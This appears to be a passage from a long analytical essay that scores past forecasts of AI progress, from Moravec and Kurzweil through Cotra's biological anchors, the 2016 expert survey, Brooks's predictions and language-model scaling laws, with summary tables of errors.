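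Most of these statements were about gadgets and society rather than what AI could do, so they are only indirect evidence about Kurzweil's forecast for 2029. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that people should trust his exponential trends more than his judgement, because he scores his own predictions at 94% and so is not learning much from his mistakes.

### Moore's law and the law of accelerating returns

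Kurzweil meant his "law of accelerating returns" to explain the pace of biological evolution, technology and computing as parts of one accelerating process. If true, the law would be a much stronger reason to trust his predicted dates than the trend in past computer speeds alone.

Armstrong and colleagues tested both ideas by imagining slightly different histories. A meteor or a nearby gamma-ray burst could have delayed the evolution of complex life by millions of years. The ancient Greeks might have started a small industrial revolution, or a worse Black Death might have ruined Europe before the Renaissance. Small, isolated populations can even lose technology, as Tasmania's did. Anyone who accepts the law of accelerating returns as a real law must hold that such events could not have changed the timetable much, which contradicts much of geology, biology and history. Armstrong and colleagues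 conclude that the law is almost certainly wrong and is best read as a literary device.

Moore's law did much better. As long as technological civilisation survived, it is hard to think of a plausible change to the last fifty years that would have stopped computers from improving exponentially. The trend had already continued through several changes of hardware, so losing one invention would probably not have ended it. It may have needed a free market, which would be an extra assumption.

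This tests whether a past pattern was an accident, and even a robust pattern can end. Moore's law passes the test, but it is only half of Kurzweil's argument. The other half, the step from computing power to ability, doesn't clearly pass. If researchers had kept writing rules by hand and never returned to neural networks, computers would probably still have reached 10¹⁶ operations a second at about the same time, but there would be much less reason to expect human-level AI in 2029.

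### Cotra's biological anchors

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, wrote a much more careful version. She forecast the arrival of "transformative AI", meaning AI with an impact on the scale of the industrial revolution. *Biological Anchors* (2022), an essay by the blogger Scott Alexander, gives her results as a 10% chance by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

Moravec and Kurzweil had estimated the computation needed to run a brain, but Cotra estimated the computation needed to train a system like one. Training takes far more, because a network needs a huge number of examples before it is useful. Nobody knew the figure, so she weighted several guesses, or anchors. For some, she started from the size of the brain and assumed the system would have to learn tasks lasting seconds, hours or years. For another, she added up the computation in the nervous systems of all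 animals over evolutionary history, nearly all of it in nematode worms.

Cotra then projected "effective compute", the amount of computation available adjusted for how efficiently programs use it. It grows when companies spend more, chips get cheaper, or researchers find better algorithms. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), Alexander puts the gap between the AI of 2020 and Cotra's targets at a factor of about 10¹², and the growth she expected at 3.6 times a year. At that constant rate, closing the gap takes about 22 years, and a tenfold error in the target moves the date by less than two years. Cotra's full model gives a later median because it combines several gaps and doesn't keep every rate constant.

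### Yudkowsky's objection

Yudkowsky thought that Cotra had repeated Moravec's mistake with better statistics. He argued that human-level AI will arrive when the available computing power reaches the amount needed, which falls as people learn more about building minds. In his view, forecasters plot the available computing power in great detail, but they can't plot how much people know or how much computing power a given amount of knowledge requires.

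He argued that the brain doesn't reveal how much computing power human-level AI needs, because brains and machines use computation so differently. A brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict human-level AI for the year in which engineers could supply a computer with 20 watts. People see that this is absurd because they know how differently food and electricity work. He thought that comparing the number of operations in brains and machines would seem just as absurd if people knew as much about how each computes.

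Defenders of the method reply that computation differs from power consumption because AI systems improved fairly steadily as developers gave them more computation, and nobody has found a similar relationship with watts. Yudkowsky's imaginary Moravec also argues that evolution built the brain without foresight, so engineers with the same amount of computation should not do much worse. Yudkowsky answers that, if this were right, the supercomputers of 1988 should have come closer to matching a spider's vision and agility.

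Cotra had already answered in her report that the cost of her route to transformative AI set a rough upper limit on the cost of building it. She didn't claim that developers would take that route, only that once they could afford it, they would take it or find a cheaper one. Yudkowsky had Open Philanthropy make this point in his dialogue, and objected that a route sets a limit only if it works. He suspected that GPT-3's design, even scaled up to the size of a brain, would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3's abilities.

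He also doubted that progress in algorithms steadily reduces the computation needed for a given result. If it did, programmers in 2006 with about 50 times the computing power used in 2021 should have been able to match any AI of 2021. He thought they couldn't have, because the methods of 2006 couldn't make good use of so much power. For example, one leading entry in a contest to predict film ratings averaged 107 separate models, since nobody then knew how to get the same benefit from one larger model.

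Yudkowsky's last complaint was that the dates fit the writer Charles Platt's joke that human-level AI is always thirty years away. In 1993, the novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge forecast superhuman intelligence within thirty years, though he gave a range of 2005 to 2030 in the same speech. Cotra's median was about thirty years after 2020. Yudkowsky admits that he also forecast badly. As a teenager in 1999, he called 2020 the most realistic date for an AI that improves itself beyond human control. The joke is weak evidence against Cotra, because "a few decades" was a sensible answer in the 1990s if human-level AI arrives around 2030. Moravec's 1988 forecast of 2010 would then be about 20 years early, which is bad, but perhaps better than the common view at the time that the question wasn't worth asking.

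Yudkowsky's argument works better against Moravec than against Cotra. In 1988, outside a few games such as chess, nobody had a program that reliably became more capable with more computation. By 2020 developers had language models that did, so Cotra could rely on an observed relationship between computation and capability as well as on estimates of the brain's computing power.

### What Cotra got wrong

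By 2022 Cotra had moved her median from about 2052 to about 2040. In 2023 the researcher Tom Davidson extended her model to include AI systems that speed up AI research, which brought its median to 2043. Both dates were still later than most forecasters would give in 2026.

*What Happened With Bio Anchors?* uses a 2025 review by John Crox to explain most of the error. Crox compared the models' inputs with data from the research group Epoch AI. Cotra and Davidson had come close on chip prices and on spending, even though the spending included huge data-centre construction. But effective compute grew by a factor of 10.7 a year instead of the predicted 3.6. At that rate, the twelve factors of ten take about 12 years instead of 22. The biggest mistake was about algorithms, which became about 3 times as efficient each year instead of the roughly 1.3 times Cotra had assumed.

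Cotra's main source on algorithms was a study of image recognition, which found that the computation needed to match AlexNet halved about every 16 months between 2012 and 2019. She assumed a slower halving time of two to three years, because researchers can improve faster on a narrow, well-defined test than on a broad ability. This adjustment was reasonable but went in the wrong direction, because matching AlexNet had become an easy task with few savings left to find, and later research found faster progress on harder tasks. Even the unadjusted rate, an efficiency gain of about 1.7 times a year, would have been too low.

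She had warned readers that she had spent the least time on this part. The blogger Nostalgebraist noticed the warning and argued that a seemingly complicated model could depend on one or two guesses. Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety group Apollo Research, wrote that the model was overconfident because it used single values for such inputs instead of ranges.

The brain estimates, which had attracted much of the criticism, had little effect on the forecast. Alexander reports that keeping only the most plausible anchor, a brain that learns tasks lasting hours to days, barely changes the result, because the extreme anchors cancel out. As in the table for Kurzweil, the assumed rate of progress mattered far more than the amount of computing power set as the target.

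Crox reran Davidson's model with Epoch's numbers and got 2030. Alexander takes this as good news for forecasting, since correcting one or two inputs would have made the 2020 report look prescient. But 2030 matches only what forecasters expect now, and no event has confirmed it yet. A critic could also repeat Yudkowsky's objection to the 2020 report, that a model with adjustable inputs tends to produce whatever date seems reasonable at the time.

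Whether a new paradigm has appeared to upset the calculation depends on how finely paradigms are counted. Alexander says that none has appeared so far, and he sees the arrival of reasoning models in 2024 as a bend in the trend, too small to vindicate Yudkowsky. He is right if paradigms are counted broadly, but reasoning models are a new paradigm on a finer count. Yudkowsky's broader argument was that 2050 was too late, because either deep learning would succeed sooner or somebody would find something better. Most forecasters now agree that 2050 was too late.

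Later modellers have mostly stopped relying on guesses about the brain. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, instead bases its estimate of the effective compute its model requires on the measured trend in the length of coding tasks that AI systems can complete.

### The long-dated forecasts in late 2026

Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind, made a forecast in 2009 that has held up unusually well so far. Kurzweil's book had helped convince him that computing power would grow exponentially for decades. AIgazine's *AGI probability forecast from 2009 points to 2028 timeline* describes his probability distribution for when artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with broadly human abilities, would arrive. The distribution peaks in the mid-2020s and has an average of about 2028. Legg left the forecast unchanged at the end of 2011.

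Legg has since split his target into "minimal AGI" and "full AGI". According to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*, minimal AGI can do the cognitive tasks that most people typically do. Full AGI, which he expects three to six years later, also covers exceptional achievements such as new scientific theories. On 25 November 2026, according to Digg, he put the chance of minimal AGI before 2028 at over 50%, and provisionally at 65%. The 65% forecast will have a Brier score of 0.12 if minimal AGI arrives in time and 0.42 if it doesn't. Minimal AGI is the easier target, so scorers will have to decide which of the two to apply to his 2009 forecast.

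Kurzweil's forecast for 2029 also can't be scored yet, but it no longer looks eccentric. If it comes true, it will be partly because two errors cancelled out. He overestimated how quickly computing would become cheaper, but his measure, the computing power that $1,000 buys, left out the billions of dollars that companies would spend on it. Cotra's forecast can't be scored yet either, although the 10% chance she gave transformative AI by 2031 now looks low. If it arrives by then, that estimate will have a Brier score of 0.81.

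### Scores

The broad and fine counts agree unless the entry says otherwise.

| Forecast and date | Kind | Outcome | Error | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1988: supercomputers reach 10¹³ operations a second by about 2010 | Trend | Happened by 2002 | +8 years | Right |
| Moravec, 1988: human-level AI around 2010, as Yudkowsky reports it | Resource | Has not happened | −16 years or worse | Wrong: enough hardware wasn't sufficient |
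| Kurzweil, 1999: 172 statements about 2009 | Mostly trend | 42% of ratings true or weakly true | Not a date error | Partly right: trends held better than his guesses about their effects |
| Kurzweil, 1999: 2 × 10¹⁶ operations a second for a few thousand dollars by 2019 | Trend | Missed | About 1,000 times too high, on a critic's comparison | Wrong: prices fell more slowly |
| Kurzweil, 1999: human-level AI in 2029 | Resource | Unresolved | Unresolved | Unresolved |
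| Yudkowsky, 1999: self-improving AI in 2020 | Jump | Has not happened | −6 years or worse | Wrong, as he later wrote |
| Legg, 2009 and 2011: AGI, average date about 2028 | Resource | Unresolved | Unresolved | Unresolved |
| Cotra, 2020: effective compute grows about 3.6 times a year | Trend | 10.7 times a year | Too low by a factor of 3 each year | Partly right: close on spending and prices, wrong on algorithms |
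| Cotra, 2020: transformative AI, 10% by 2031, 50% by 2052 | Resource | Unresolved | Unresolved | Unresolved |
| Yudkowsky, 2021: the GPT design stops improving not far beyond GPT-3 | Stall | Its successors went much further, with changes | Not tested if "exact design" is strict; otherwise wrong on the broad count, open on the fine count | Unresolved |
| Yudkowsky, 2021: a new method or faster progress will beat 2050 | Successor or jump | Unresolved | Unresolved | Faster progress so far; a new method only on the fine count |
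| Cotra, 2022: 50% by about 2040 | Resource | Unresolved | Unresolved | Unresolved |
| Davidson, 2023: median of 2043 | Resource | Unresolved | Unresolved | Unresolved |
| Legg, November 2026: 65% for minimal AGI before 2028 | Not stated | Unresolved | Unresolved | Unresolved |

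## What forecasters expected of deep learning, 2012–2019

Moravec and Kurzweil left the method out of their forecasts. After AlexNet's success in 2012, many forecasters instead assumed that future AI would resemble the AI of their day, and expected it either to do more of the same or to reach its limits.

Most of that AI relied on supervised learning, in which a network learns from labelled examples until it usually gives good answers for inputs it hasn't seen. AlexNet learned from about 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 categories. By 2016 supervised networks could recognise faces, transcribe clear speech and translate ordinary sentences. But each network could do only the task it was trained on, and a new task usually needed new labels.

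### From current methods to future abilities

In November 2016 Andrew Ng, who then led AI research at the Chinese search company Baidu, published a table of such tasks in the *Harvard Business Review*. Each row listed an input, a response and a use. A network could, for example, estimate from a loan application whether the applicant would repay, or transcribe an audio clip. Erdil points out that the table omits question answering, reading comprehension, image generation, programming and mathematics, the abilities people noticed most in 2025.

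Ng was describing the AI of 2016, so that isn't a failed forecast. He did forecast, as a rule of thumb, that AI could probably automate any mental task that takes a typical person less than a second, either now or soon. This has held up fairly well for recognising things in pictures and sound. A reader who took one second as the limit would have ruled out AI writing essays and computer programs, though Ng didn't claim that AI would fail at longer tasks.

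Frey and Osborne, an economist and a machine-learning researcher at Oxford, had made a stronger claim in 2013. In a passage that Erdil quotes, they wrote that what computers can do depends on "the ability of a programmer to write a set of procedures or rules". This describes an expert system better than it describes AlexNet, which had learned to recognise objects from examples. Frey and Osborne knew that machine learning was spreading to less routine work, but they still expected computers to struggle with creativity, social skills and handling objects in cluttered places. They gave writers about a 4% chance of automation and truck drivers 79%, but ten years later language models could write competent essays and most trucks still had drivers.

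They also estimated that 47% of American jobs were at high risk, perhaps within a decade or two. Low unemployment in 2023 doesn't refute this, because they were estimating what machines could technically do, not how many people would lose their jobs. The order in which the abilities arrived is better evidence against them, although they were right that handling objects would stay hard.

In their 2018 book *Prediction Machines*, the economists Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb described recent AI as an advance in statistics that would make prediction cheap. They expected companies to use many more predictions and people to judge what to do with them. Erdil thinks they repeated Frey and Osborne's mistake by assuming that later AI would resemble the supervised networks of the time. This is only partly fair, because developers train language models to predict the next word, so the economists'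 description of the technique also fits later systems. But it was a poor guide to what those systems could do, since a program that predicts words well enough can estimate whether a borrower will repay and also write the loan contract.

### Hinton and the radiologists

Geoffrey Hinton, who built AlexNet with two of his students, made the period's best-known extrapolation from the current method. At a conference in Toronto in 2016, he said that people should stop training radiologists because it was obvious that deep learning would do better than them within five years, though he added that it might take ten. Radiology looked ideal for supervised learning, since hospitals had millions of scans and specialists had already written a report on most of them.

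Hinton was right about some narrow tasks. In 2020 researchers at Google reported that their network had outperformed six radiologists at finding breast cancer in a set of mammograms. But by 2021 no system could both look for hundreds of conditions, many of them rare, and compare each scan with older ones and with the patient's history, as radiologists do.

His advice, which was about adoption, was worse than his forecast of ability. American hospitals offered a record number of training places in radiology in 2025. A network that reads one type of scan better than a person doesn't do the rest of a radiologist's job, and hospitals may order more scans when reading them gets cheaper. Hinton later said he had meant only image analysis, but he didn't make that clear in 2016, so the score uses his original wording.

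### Hanson's extrapolation from experts' guesses

In August 2012, shortly before AlexNet's victory, the economist Robin Hanson tried to extrapolate overall AI progress in *AI Progress Estimate*. He had been an AI researcher until 1993 and had just returned to one of the field's conferences. The demonstration that impressed him most was a program that described short videos in sentences. Human judges rated 26.7% of its sentences as true, and 7.9% as describing something important in the video.

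Hanson guessed that his part of the field had come 5 to 10% of the way to human-level ability in 20 years, without noticeably speeding up. A few colleagues with similar experience roughly agreed. If researchers cover a fraction f of the distance in n years and continue at the same speed, the time left is

n(1 − f) / f

If AI had come 10% of the way to human level in 20 years, the rest would take another 180 years at the same rate, or 380 years if it had come only 5% of the way. Hanson concluded that human-level AI was probably at least a century away, and perhaps many centuries.

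Hanson kept asking specialists until 2017, so the method can be checked by subfield. In 2013 Claire Cardie estimated that natural language research had come 20% of the way to human ability in 20 years. At that rate, programs would match people at language in 2093. Language models could converse and write about almost any subject by 2023, some 70 years sooner. In 2014 Aaron Dollar estimated less than 1% for robotic grasping, which implies about two thousand more years. Robot hands have improved slowly since then, though that figure sounds absurd. So far the formula has done worse where a new method arrived, as in language, than where none has.

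AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* shows that the result depends heavily on who is asked. The formula gives a median of 372 years from 2020 until human-level AI when applied to the answers Hanson collected, but 36 years when applied to a larger group of machine-learning researchers surveyed in 2016. Hanson had asked only people with at least 20 years in their field. In the 2016 group, the answers of the eight people with that much experience imply 142 years, while those of people with less than ten years' experience imply 24. The less experienced researchers may have overrated recent work. But if most of the progress was recent, the average rate over a long career will underestimate future progress, and 67% of the 2016 group said that progress in their subfield was speeding up.

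### The 2016 survey

That larger group answered a survey by Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017), published in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*. In May and June 2016 they contacted 1,634 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences the year before, and 352 responded (21%). They asked when AI would reach each of 32 milestones, and at least 24 people considered each one. A milestone counted as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could reach it in less than a year, even if it chose not to.

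Scott Alexander, in *Through a Glass Darkly*, compared the median dates with what had happened by 2023. The table gives some of his results.

| Milestone | Median date | Reached | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play well enough to win the World Series of Poker | 2019 | 2019 | 0 |
| Write a high-school history essay | 2023 | 2023 | 0 |
| Write Python code for simple algorithms | 2026 | 2021 | +5 years |
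| Transcribe speech as well as a person | 2026 | 2022 | +4 years |
| Beat the best StarCraft players | 2020 | Not by 2023 | −3 years or worse |
| Beat the best Angry Birds players | 2020 | Not by 2023 | −3 years or worse |
| Fold laundry as well as the best people | 2021–2022 | Not by 2023 | −1 year or worse |

Patrick Levermore (2023) scored all 32 milestones as of February 2023. He judged that AI had reached ten, while the respondents had expected about nine, and gave their median forecasts a Brier score of 0.21. The score would have worsened to 0.27 if every predicted wait had been multiplied by 1.5, and to 0.29 if every wait had been divided by 1.5. Shuffling the dates among the milestones gave 0.31. So the respondents' general sense of the pace was good.

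The respondents were much worse at predicting which milestones would come first. Giving each of the 32 milestones a 31% chance would also have scored 0.21, though nobody in 2016 could have known that 31% was the right figure. Levermore rounded probabilities down, which probably worsened the respondents' score slightly. They expected too much progress in games and robotics and too little in writing and programming. Games were the field's great success in 2016, the year AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, so respondents may have extrapolated from what AI was already doing. Some game milestones may also have been missed for lack of interest, since large laboratories had little reason to put much work into Angry Birds.

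Alexander found another reason to doubt the good result. Grace's team asked the same questions again in 2022, mostly to different people. Nine milestones were reached before the median forecast date and none after it. The new respondents expected a program good enough for the World Series of Poker in 2027, although a program had already beaten a former champion in 2019. Across all the milestones, the typical forecast date was three years later than in 2016. Alexander suspects that people partly choose a number of years that sounds right for a hard problem, whatever year it is, and that those numbers happened to be about right in 2016.

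The wording of the questions also affected the answers. When asked when AI would have an even chance of producing a top-forty song, respondents gave a median of ten years, but when asked how likely this was within ten years, they gave 27.5%. Grace and colleagues averaged the two kinds of answer, which moved their published date for the school essay to 2026. Alexander used only the answers to the first kind of question, which gave 2023. The essay forecast was therefore exactly right by Alexander's method and three years late by the published one.

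The effect was far larger for human-level AI. Respondents gave an even chance that machines would do "every task better and more cheaply than human workers" within 45 years, by 2061. They gave 122 years, until 2138, for machines that could take over every occupation. Machines that do every task better and more cheaply could also do every job, so the second date should be no later than the first. Answers also varied by region, from 30 years among researchers who had studied in Asia to 74 among those who had studied in North America. These gaps are so wide that neither date deserves much weight, regardless of how well the same people forecast poker.

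### Brooks and the "next big thing"

Unlike most of the survey's respondents, Brooks made forecasts that he would have to defend in public. The roboticist, who had backed layered behaviours in 1990, published a long list of dated predictions on 1 January 2018 and promised to review it every year until 2050. He thought that AI was less than 1% of the way to human-level intelligence, but admitted that he had made up the number.

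Brooks predicted that by 2020 the popular press would run stories that the era of deep learning was over, and that between 2023 and 2027 people would generally agree on the "next big thing" beyond it. He didn't name this successor, but he expected that somebody was already working on it and had published papers. He also wrote that people would claim the title for other things before 2023, and that none of those claims would prove correct.

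A commenter called Yann objected that the general idea of deep learning, combining adjustable parts and tuning them with examples, wasn't going away. Brooks agreed, replying that only the "hype bubble" would burst and that AI would get a new "poster child", while the existing techniques would stay useful. His reply suggests he was predicting a change in what was fashionable, but the words "beyond deep learning" in his list suggest a change of method, so the forecast has to be scored on both readings.

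In his review of 1 January 2021, Brooks (2021) counted the press prediction as correct, mainly because of an article in *The Economist* about people starting to understand AI's limitations. That verdict is generous, because reporting on AI's limits is not the same as declaring the end of an era. Brooks also compared GPT-3 to a ouija board and wrote that its "random rants" would keep it out of any serious product. Within two years, companies were selling writing and programming assistants built on GPT-3 and its relatives.

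Brooks was slow to recognise the next big thing he had predicted. In his *Predictions Scorecard, 2023 January 01*, a month after the release of ChatGPT, he wrote that large language models "may find a niche". He saw more promise in neuro-symbolic AI, which combines neural networks with explicit symbols, though he doubted that it would last. A year later he decided that large language models were the next big thing, and that it had arrived in 2023. In January 2025 he admitted that it was a surprise they worked so well.

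In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) answers "No and yes" to whether he saw language models coming. He had no idea that they would be the next big thing, but he got the date right, which he attributes to luck, and the key paper had indeed appeared in June 2017.

Whether Brooks was right depends on what counts as a new paradigm. Pretrained language models won general recognition in 2023, inside his window, so he was right about the timing if they count as one. His added claim about earlier candidates would still be wrong, because people had already hailed GPT-3 in 2020 and were largely right to. If language models are instead part of deep learning, nothing beyond it has arrived yet, and Brooks has until the end of 2027. His own history of the technology favours treating them as part of deep learning. His 2026 post, *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*,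 traces one line of research from the first model neurons in 1943 through the image networks of 2012 to today's language models.

Even on the fine count, he deserves only modest credit, because a forecast that allows five years and names no method is fairly easy to meet in a field that attracts this much enthusiasm. Someone who believed the forecast in 2018 would have expected a change, but would not have known that programs would soon write essays and code.

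Brooks did better on robots. He predicted that dexterous robot hands would not be generally available before 2030, and that no robot would help elderly people with several physical tasks, such as washing and getting out of bed, before 2028. In mid-2026, 18 months early, Brooks called the second prediction correct in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, because nobody had shown a robot that could reliably do even one of these tasks. A "no earlier than" forecast fails only if the event comes early, so a long delay never counts against it. Still, these two forecasts were better guides than the 2016 survey's date for folding laundry. Brooks says he was too optimistic about home robots.

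### Scores

Unless the entry gives two verdicts, the broad and fine counts agree.

| Forecast and date | Kind | Outcome | Error | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hanson, 2012: human-level AI at least a century away | Trend, from guessed progress | Unresolved | Unresolved | Unresolved |
| Hanson's method with Cardie's 20%, 2013: human-level language in 2093 | Trend, from guessed progress | Language models by about 2023 | About +70 years | Wrong: progress sped up |
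| Frey and Osborne, 2013: programmers' rules set the limit | Stall | Networks learned tasks nobody could write rules for | Wrong | Wrong |
| Frey and Osborne, 2013: creative work resists automation | Stall | Language models wrote competent essays by 2023 | Wrong on ability; adoption still open | Wrong |
| Frey and Osborne, 2013: handling objects resists automation | Stall | Still hard for robots | Right so far | Right so far |
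| Ng, 2016: AI can soon do most one-second mental tasks | Method | Largely true of recognition | Mostly right, no date given | Right |
| Hinton, 2016: better than radiologists by 2021, or perhaps 2026 | Method | Better at some narrow tasks by 2020 | Missed for the whole job by 2021; later date not settled | Partly right: scans suited the method, but the job is wider |
| Hinton, 2016: stop training radiologists | Adoption | Record training places in 2025 | Wrong | Wrong: ability didn't remove demand |
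| Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2018: AI is cheap prediction | Method | Word prediction also produced writing and code | Right about the technique; poor guide to abilities | Partly right |
| 2016 survey: 32 milestones | Not stated | 10 reached by February 2023, about 9 expected | Brier score 0.21 | None given |
| 2016 survey: AI does every task better by 2061, or every job by 2138 | Not stated | Unresolved | Unresolved | None given |
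| Brooks, 2018: press stories by 2020 that deep learning is over | Stall, as the press sees it | Stories about its limits | Right only on a generous reading | Wrong if it meant the method; partly right about hype |
| Brooks, 2018: next big thing beyond deep learning, 2023 to 2027 | Successor, unnamed | Language models in 2023 | Broad count: not met so far; fine count: right | None given for the method |
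| Brooks, 2018: no dexterous hands on general sale before 2030 | Stall | None by late 2026 | Right so far | Right so far |
| Brooks, 2021: GPT-3 won't be part of a serious product | Stall | Companies sold products built on it by 2022 | Wrong | Wrong |

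## Scaling language models, 2019–2023

Brooks dismissed GPT-3 in early 2021, but some people had already concluded that language models would keep improving as they got bigger. They had a formula, fitted to many experiments, that predicted how well a larger model would guess the next word of a text. The formula didn't predict what the model could do with that skill, and forecasts of test scores in these years were mostly too low.

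### Pretraining

To pretrain a language model, developers give it an enormous amount of text and make it guess each next token, which is a word or part of a word. The model assigns a probability to every possible token. Its penalty is the logarithmic score (using natural logarithms), which is 1.6 if it gave 20% to the token that came next and 0.7 if it gave 50%. Researchers call the average penalty the loss, and they use backpropagation to adjust the model's weights to reduce it.

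*The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), an essay by the pseudonymous writer Gwern, explains how learning to predict text could teach a model more than word prediction. The model first learns which letters are common, then which words exist, then which words tend to appear together. These easy lessons remove most of the loss, or prediction error. Guessing at random whether Janelle is "he" or "she" adds less than 0.02 bits per character to the loss, yet any reader would notice the mistake. To remove the remaining errors, a model would have to know that ice cream doesn't melt in a freezer and remember which characters in a story are dead. Gwern therefore thought the last small reductions in loss were the most valuable, but acknowledged that the world might not contain enough text, or that models might never get beyond surface patterns.

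### The scaling law

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models with up to 1.5 billion weights, mostly at OpenAI, and compared their losses. With enough text and the best model size for the budget, the loss followed a power law:

L(C) = (C₀ / C)^0.05

Here C is the computing power used in training and C₀ is a constant, so the loss is proportional to C^(−0.05). Ten times the computing power cuts the loss by about 11%, because 10^(−0.05) is about 0.89. A hundred times cuts it by 21% and a thousand times by 29%. Halving the loss takes 2²⁰, or about a million, times the computing power.

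The returns diminished steeply but predictably, and Kaplan and colleagues saw no sign of the curve levelling off in the range they studied. They knew it had to level off eventually, because no model can predict text perfectly, and they estimated where. They calculated that the best use of ten times the computing power was to make the model about five times larger and train it on only twice as much text. Eventually, there would be too little text for the model to reach the loss that the law predicted. They put this point at about 10,000 petaflop-days, give or take a factor of ten. (A petaflop-day is a day's work for a computer that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second.) Gwern gives GPT-3's training as 3,640 petaflop-days, so the estimated limit was less than three times the computing power used to train GPT-3.

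### Why a predictable loss doesn't give a date

To predict when a model will gain an ability, a forecaster also needs to know the loss at which the ability appears and the year in which somebody will pay for the necessary computing power. Suppose the forecaster expects a model to write working programs once its loss has fallen by 20%. With an exponent of 0.05, that takes 87 times the computing power. If the ability requires a 30% reduction instead, it takes about 1,250 times the computing power. If the largest training runs grow fourfold a year, the larger reduction takes five years rather than three.

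A forecast that was off by two years would be quite good, but nobody knew what loss corresponded to any interesting ability. Kaplan and colleagues warned that smooth progress in the loss might hide "seemingly qualitative changes in capability", much as one can't tell from economic growth figures which inventions caused the growth. In *Extrapolating GPT-N performance*, Finnveden (2020) pointed out that nobody could read future test scores directly from the scaling laws for loss. He instead extended GPT-3's scores on each test separately, using results from eight sizes of model.

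### The believers in scale

The scaling hypothesis goes further than the scaling law by claiming that, given a suitable design, researchers can get increasingly intelligent behaviour just by making the network larger and training it on more varied data. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, has recalled that most people in machine learning were not convinced this would work. OpenAI acted on the belief by building GPT-3, which was 117 times larger than GPT-2 and, by Gwern's estimate, cost about $5 million to train. Gwern wrote in 2020 that Sutskever, Dario Amodei and others at OpenAI believed the hypothesis, while DeepMind still expected to have to invent the right algorithm for each part of the mind.

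GPT-3's loss was close to the predicted curve. The model could also do tasks nobody had specifically trained it for, such as unscrambling anagrams after seeing a few examples. Gwern admitted having expected the curve to bend by 100 billion weights, well below GPT-3's 175 billion.

Gwern then extended the curve and projected that a GPT-4 with a thousand times GPT-3's computing power would have a loss of about 1.24, compared with GPT-3's 1.73. Gwern did not know what such a model could do, and knew of nobody who did. GPT-3 had cut GPT-2's loss by only a quarter, from about 2.3. Gwern thought it had halved the loss, having compared GPT-3's 1.73, which is in natural-logarithm units, with a figure for GPT-2 of 3.3, which is in bits. If a cut of a quarter was enough for such a visible change in ability, the loss was an even less intuitive guide to ability than Gwern supposed.

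Gwern misjudged the competition, though, thinking it unlikely that many organisations would change their approach, let alone start an arms race. Gwern's May 2022 follow-up, *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, described several rivals to GPT-3 and reported that DeepMind and Google Brain were now prioritising scale.

### The correction of 2022

Kaplan and colleagues had suggested that model size might matter more than the amount of training data. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), this advice led to the rush to build very large models such as GPT-3. DeepMind researchers later trained more than 400 models for *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) and found that the advice was wrong. Model size and training text should grow at the same rate, so a developer with ten times the computing power should train a model about 3.2 times larger on about 3.2 times as much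 text.

To test this, DeepMind trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights, using the same amount of computation as its earlier model Gopher, which had 280 billion. It trained Chinchilla on four times as much text. Chinchilla beat Gopher on a wide range of tests, and also beat a 530-billion-weight model from other companies.

Anyone who forecast progress by counting weights would have been confused in 2022, when one of the best models was less than half the size of GPT-3. Computing power was a better quantity to extend, and the correction meant that each unit of it could improve models more than people had thought. The correction also removed most of the reason for the predicted limit. If training text grows with the square root of computing power, C, the lowest loss that the text allows falls roughly as C^(−0.048). That is almost as fast as the loss falls under the scaling law, so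 the two curves barely approach each other. Developers would still have trouble if they ran out of text.

### GPT-4's advance predictions

Shortly after GPT-4's training began, OpenAI used this approach to predict the model's final loss on a body of OpenAI's own code. The company fitted the curve L = aC^b + c to models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computing power. Here L is the loss, C is computing power, b is negative, and c is the part of the loss that no amount of computing power removes. The prediction was very accurate, according to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023).

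OpenAI also predicted GPT-4's coding ability, measured by HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. A model passes a problem if its program works. In models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute, the average negative logarithm of the pass rate fell roughly as a power law as compute increased, and the researchers extended this trend to GPT-4. They sorted the problems into six groups by difficulty and recorded their predictions before training finished. The GPT-4 Technical Report shows that the prediction for one group was very accurate and says that the others were almost as accurate, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest problems.

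OpenAI's forecast of GPT-4's performance is probably the best resource extrapolation in the history of AI forecasting, but it was narrow. OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems. It published the predictions only with the results, and it kept GPT-4's size and computing power secret, so outsiders can't repeat the calculation. The GPT-4 Technical Report contains no advance prediction for the simulated bar exam, on which GPT-4 scored around the top 10% of test takers and its predecessor GPT-3.5 around the bottom 10%. On a task called Hindsight Neglect, earlier models had done worse as they got larger. GPT-4 reversed that trend, so a forecaster who extended it would have predicted a decline instead of an improvement.

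### Abilities that seem to appear suddenly

In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues at Google called an ability "emergent" if small models lack it and larger ones have it. On many tests, scores had stayed near chance through several sizes of model and then risen sharply. Such jumps are hard to predict by extending trends, because nobody can tell from a flat score when it will rise.

Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2023 that a sudden jump in a model's score often results from how the test is graded. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and counts only if every token is right. A model that gets each token right half the time gives a perfect answer about once in a thousand tries. At 80% per token it succeeds 11% of the time, and at 95% it succeeds 60% of the time. As accuracy per token improves steadily, the score stays near zero for a long time and then climbs steeply.

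*Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (2023) turns this into a formula. If the loss on each token of the answer falls as a power of the model's size N, the chance of a fully correct answer is about exp(−cN^(−α)), where c and α are positive constants. This formula is very similar to the one OpenAI used for programming. A forecaster can apply it by letting small models try a problem enough times to detect a success rate as low as one in ten thousand, since a score of zero in ten attempts gives no point to extrapolate from.

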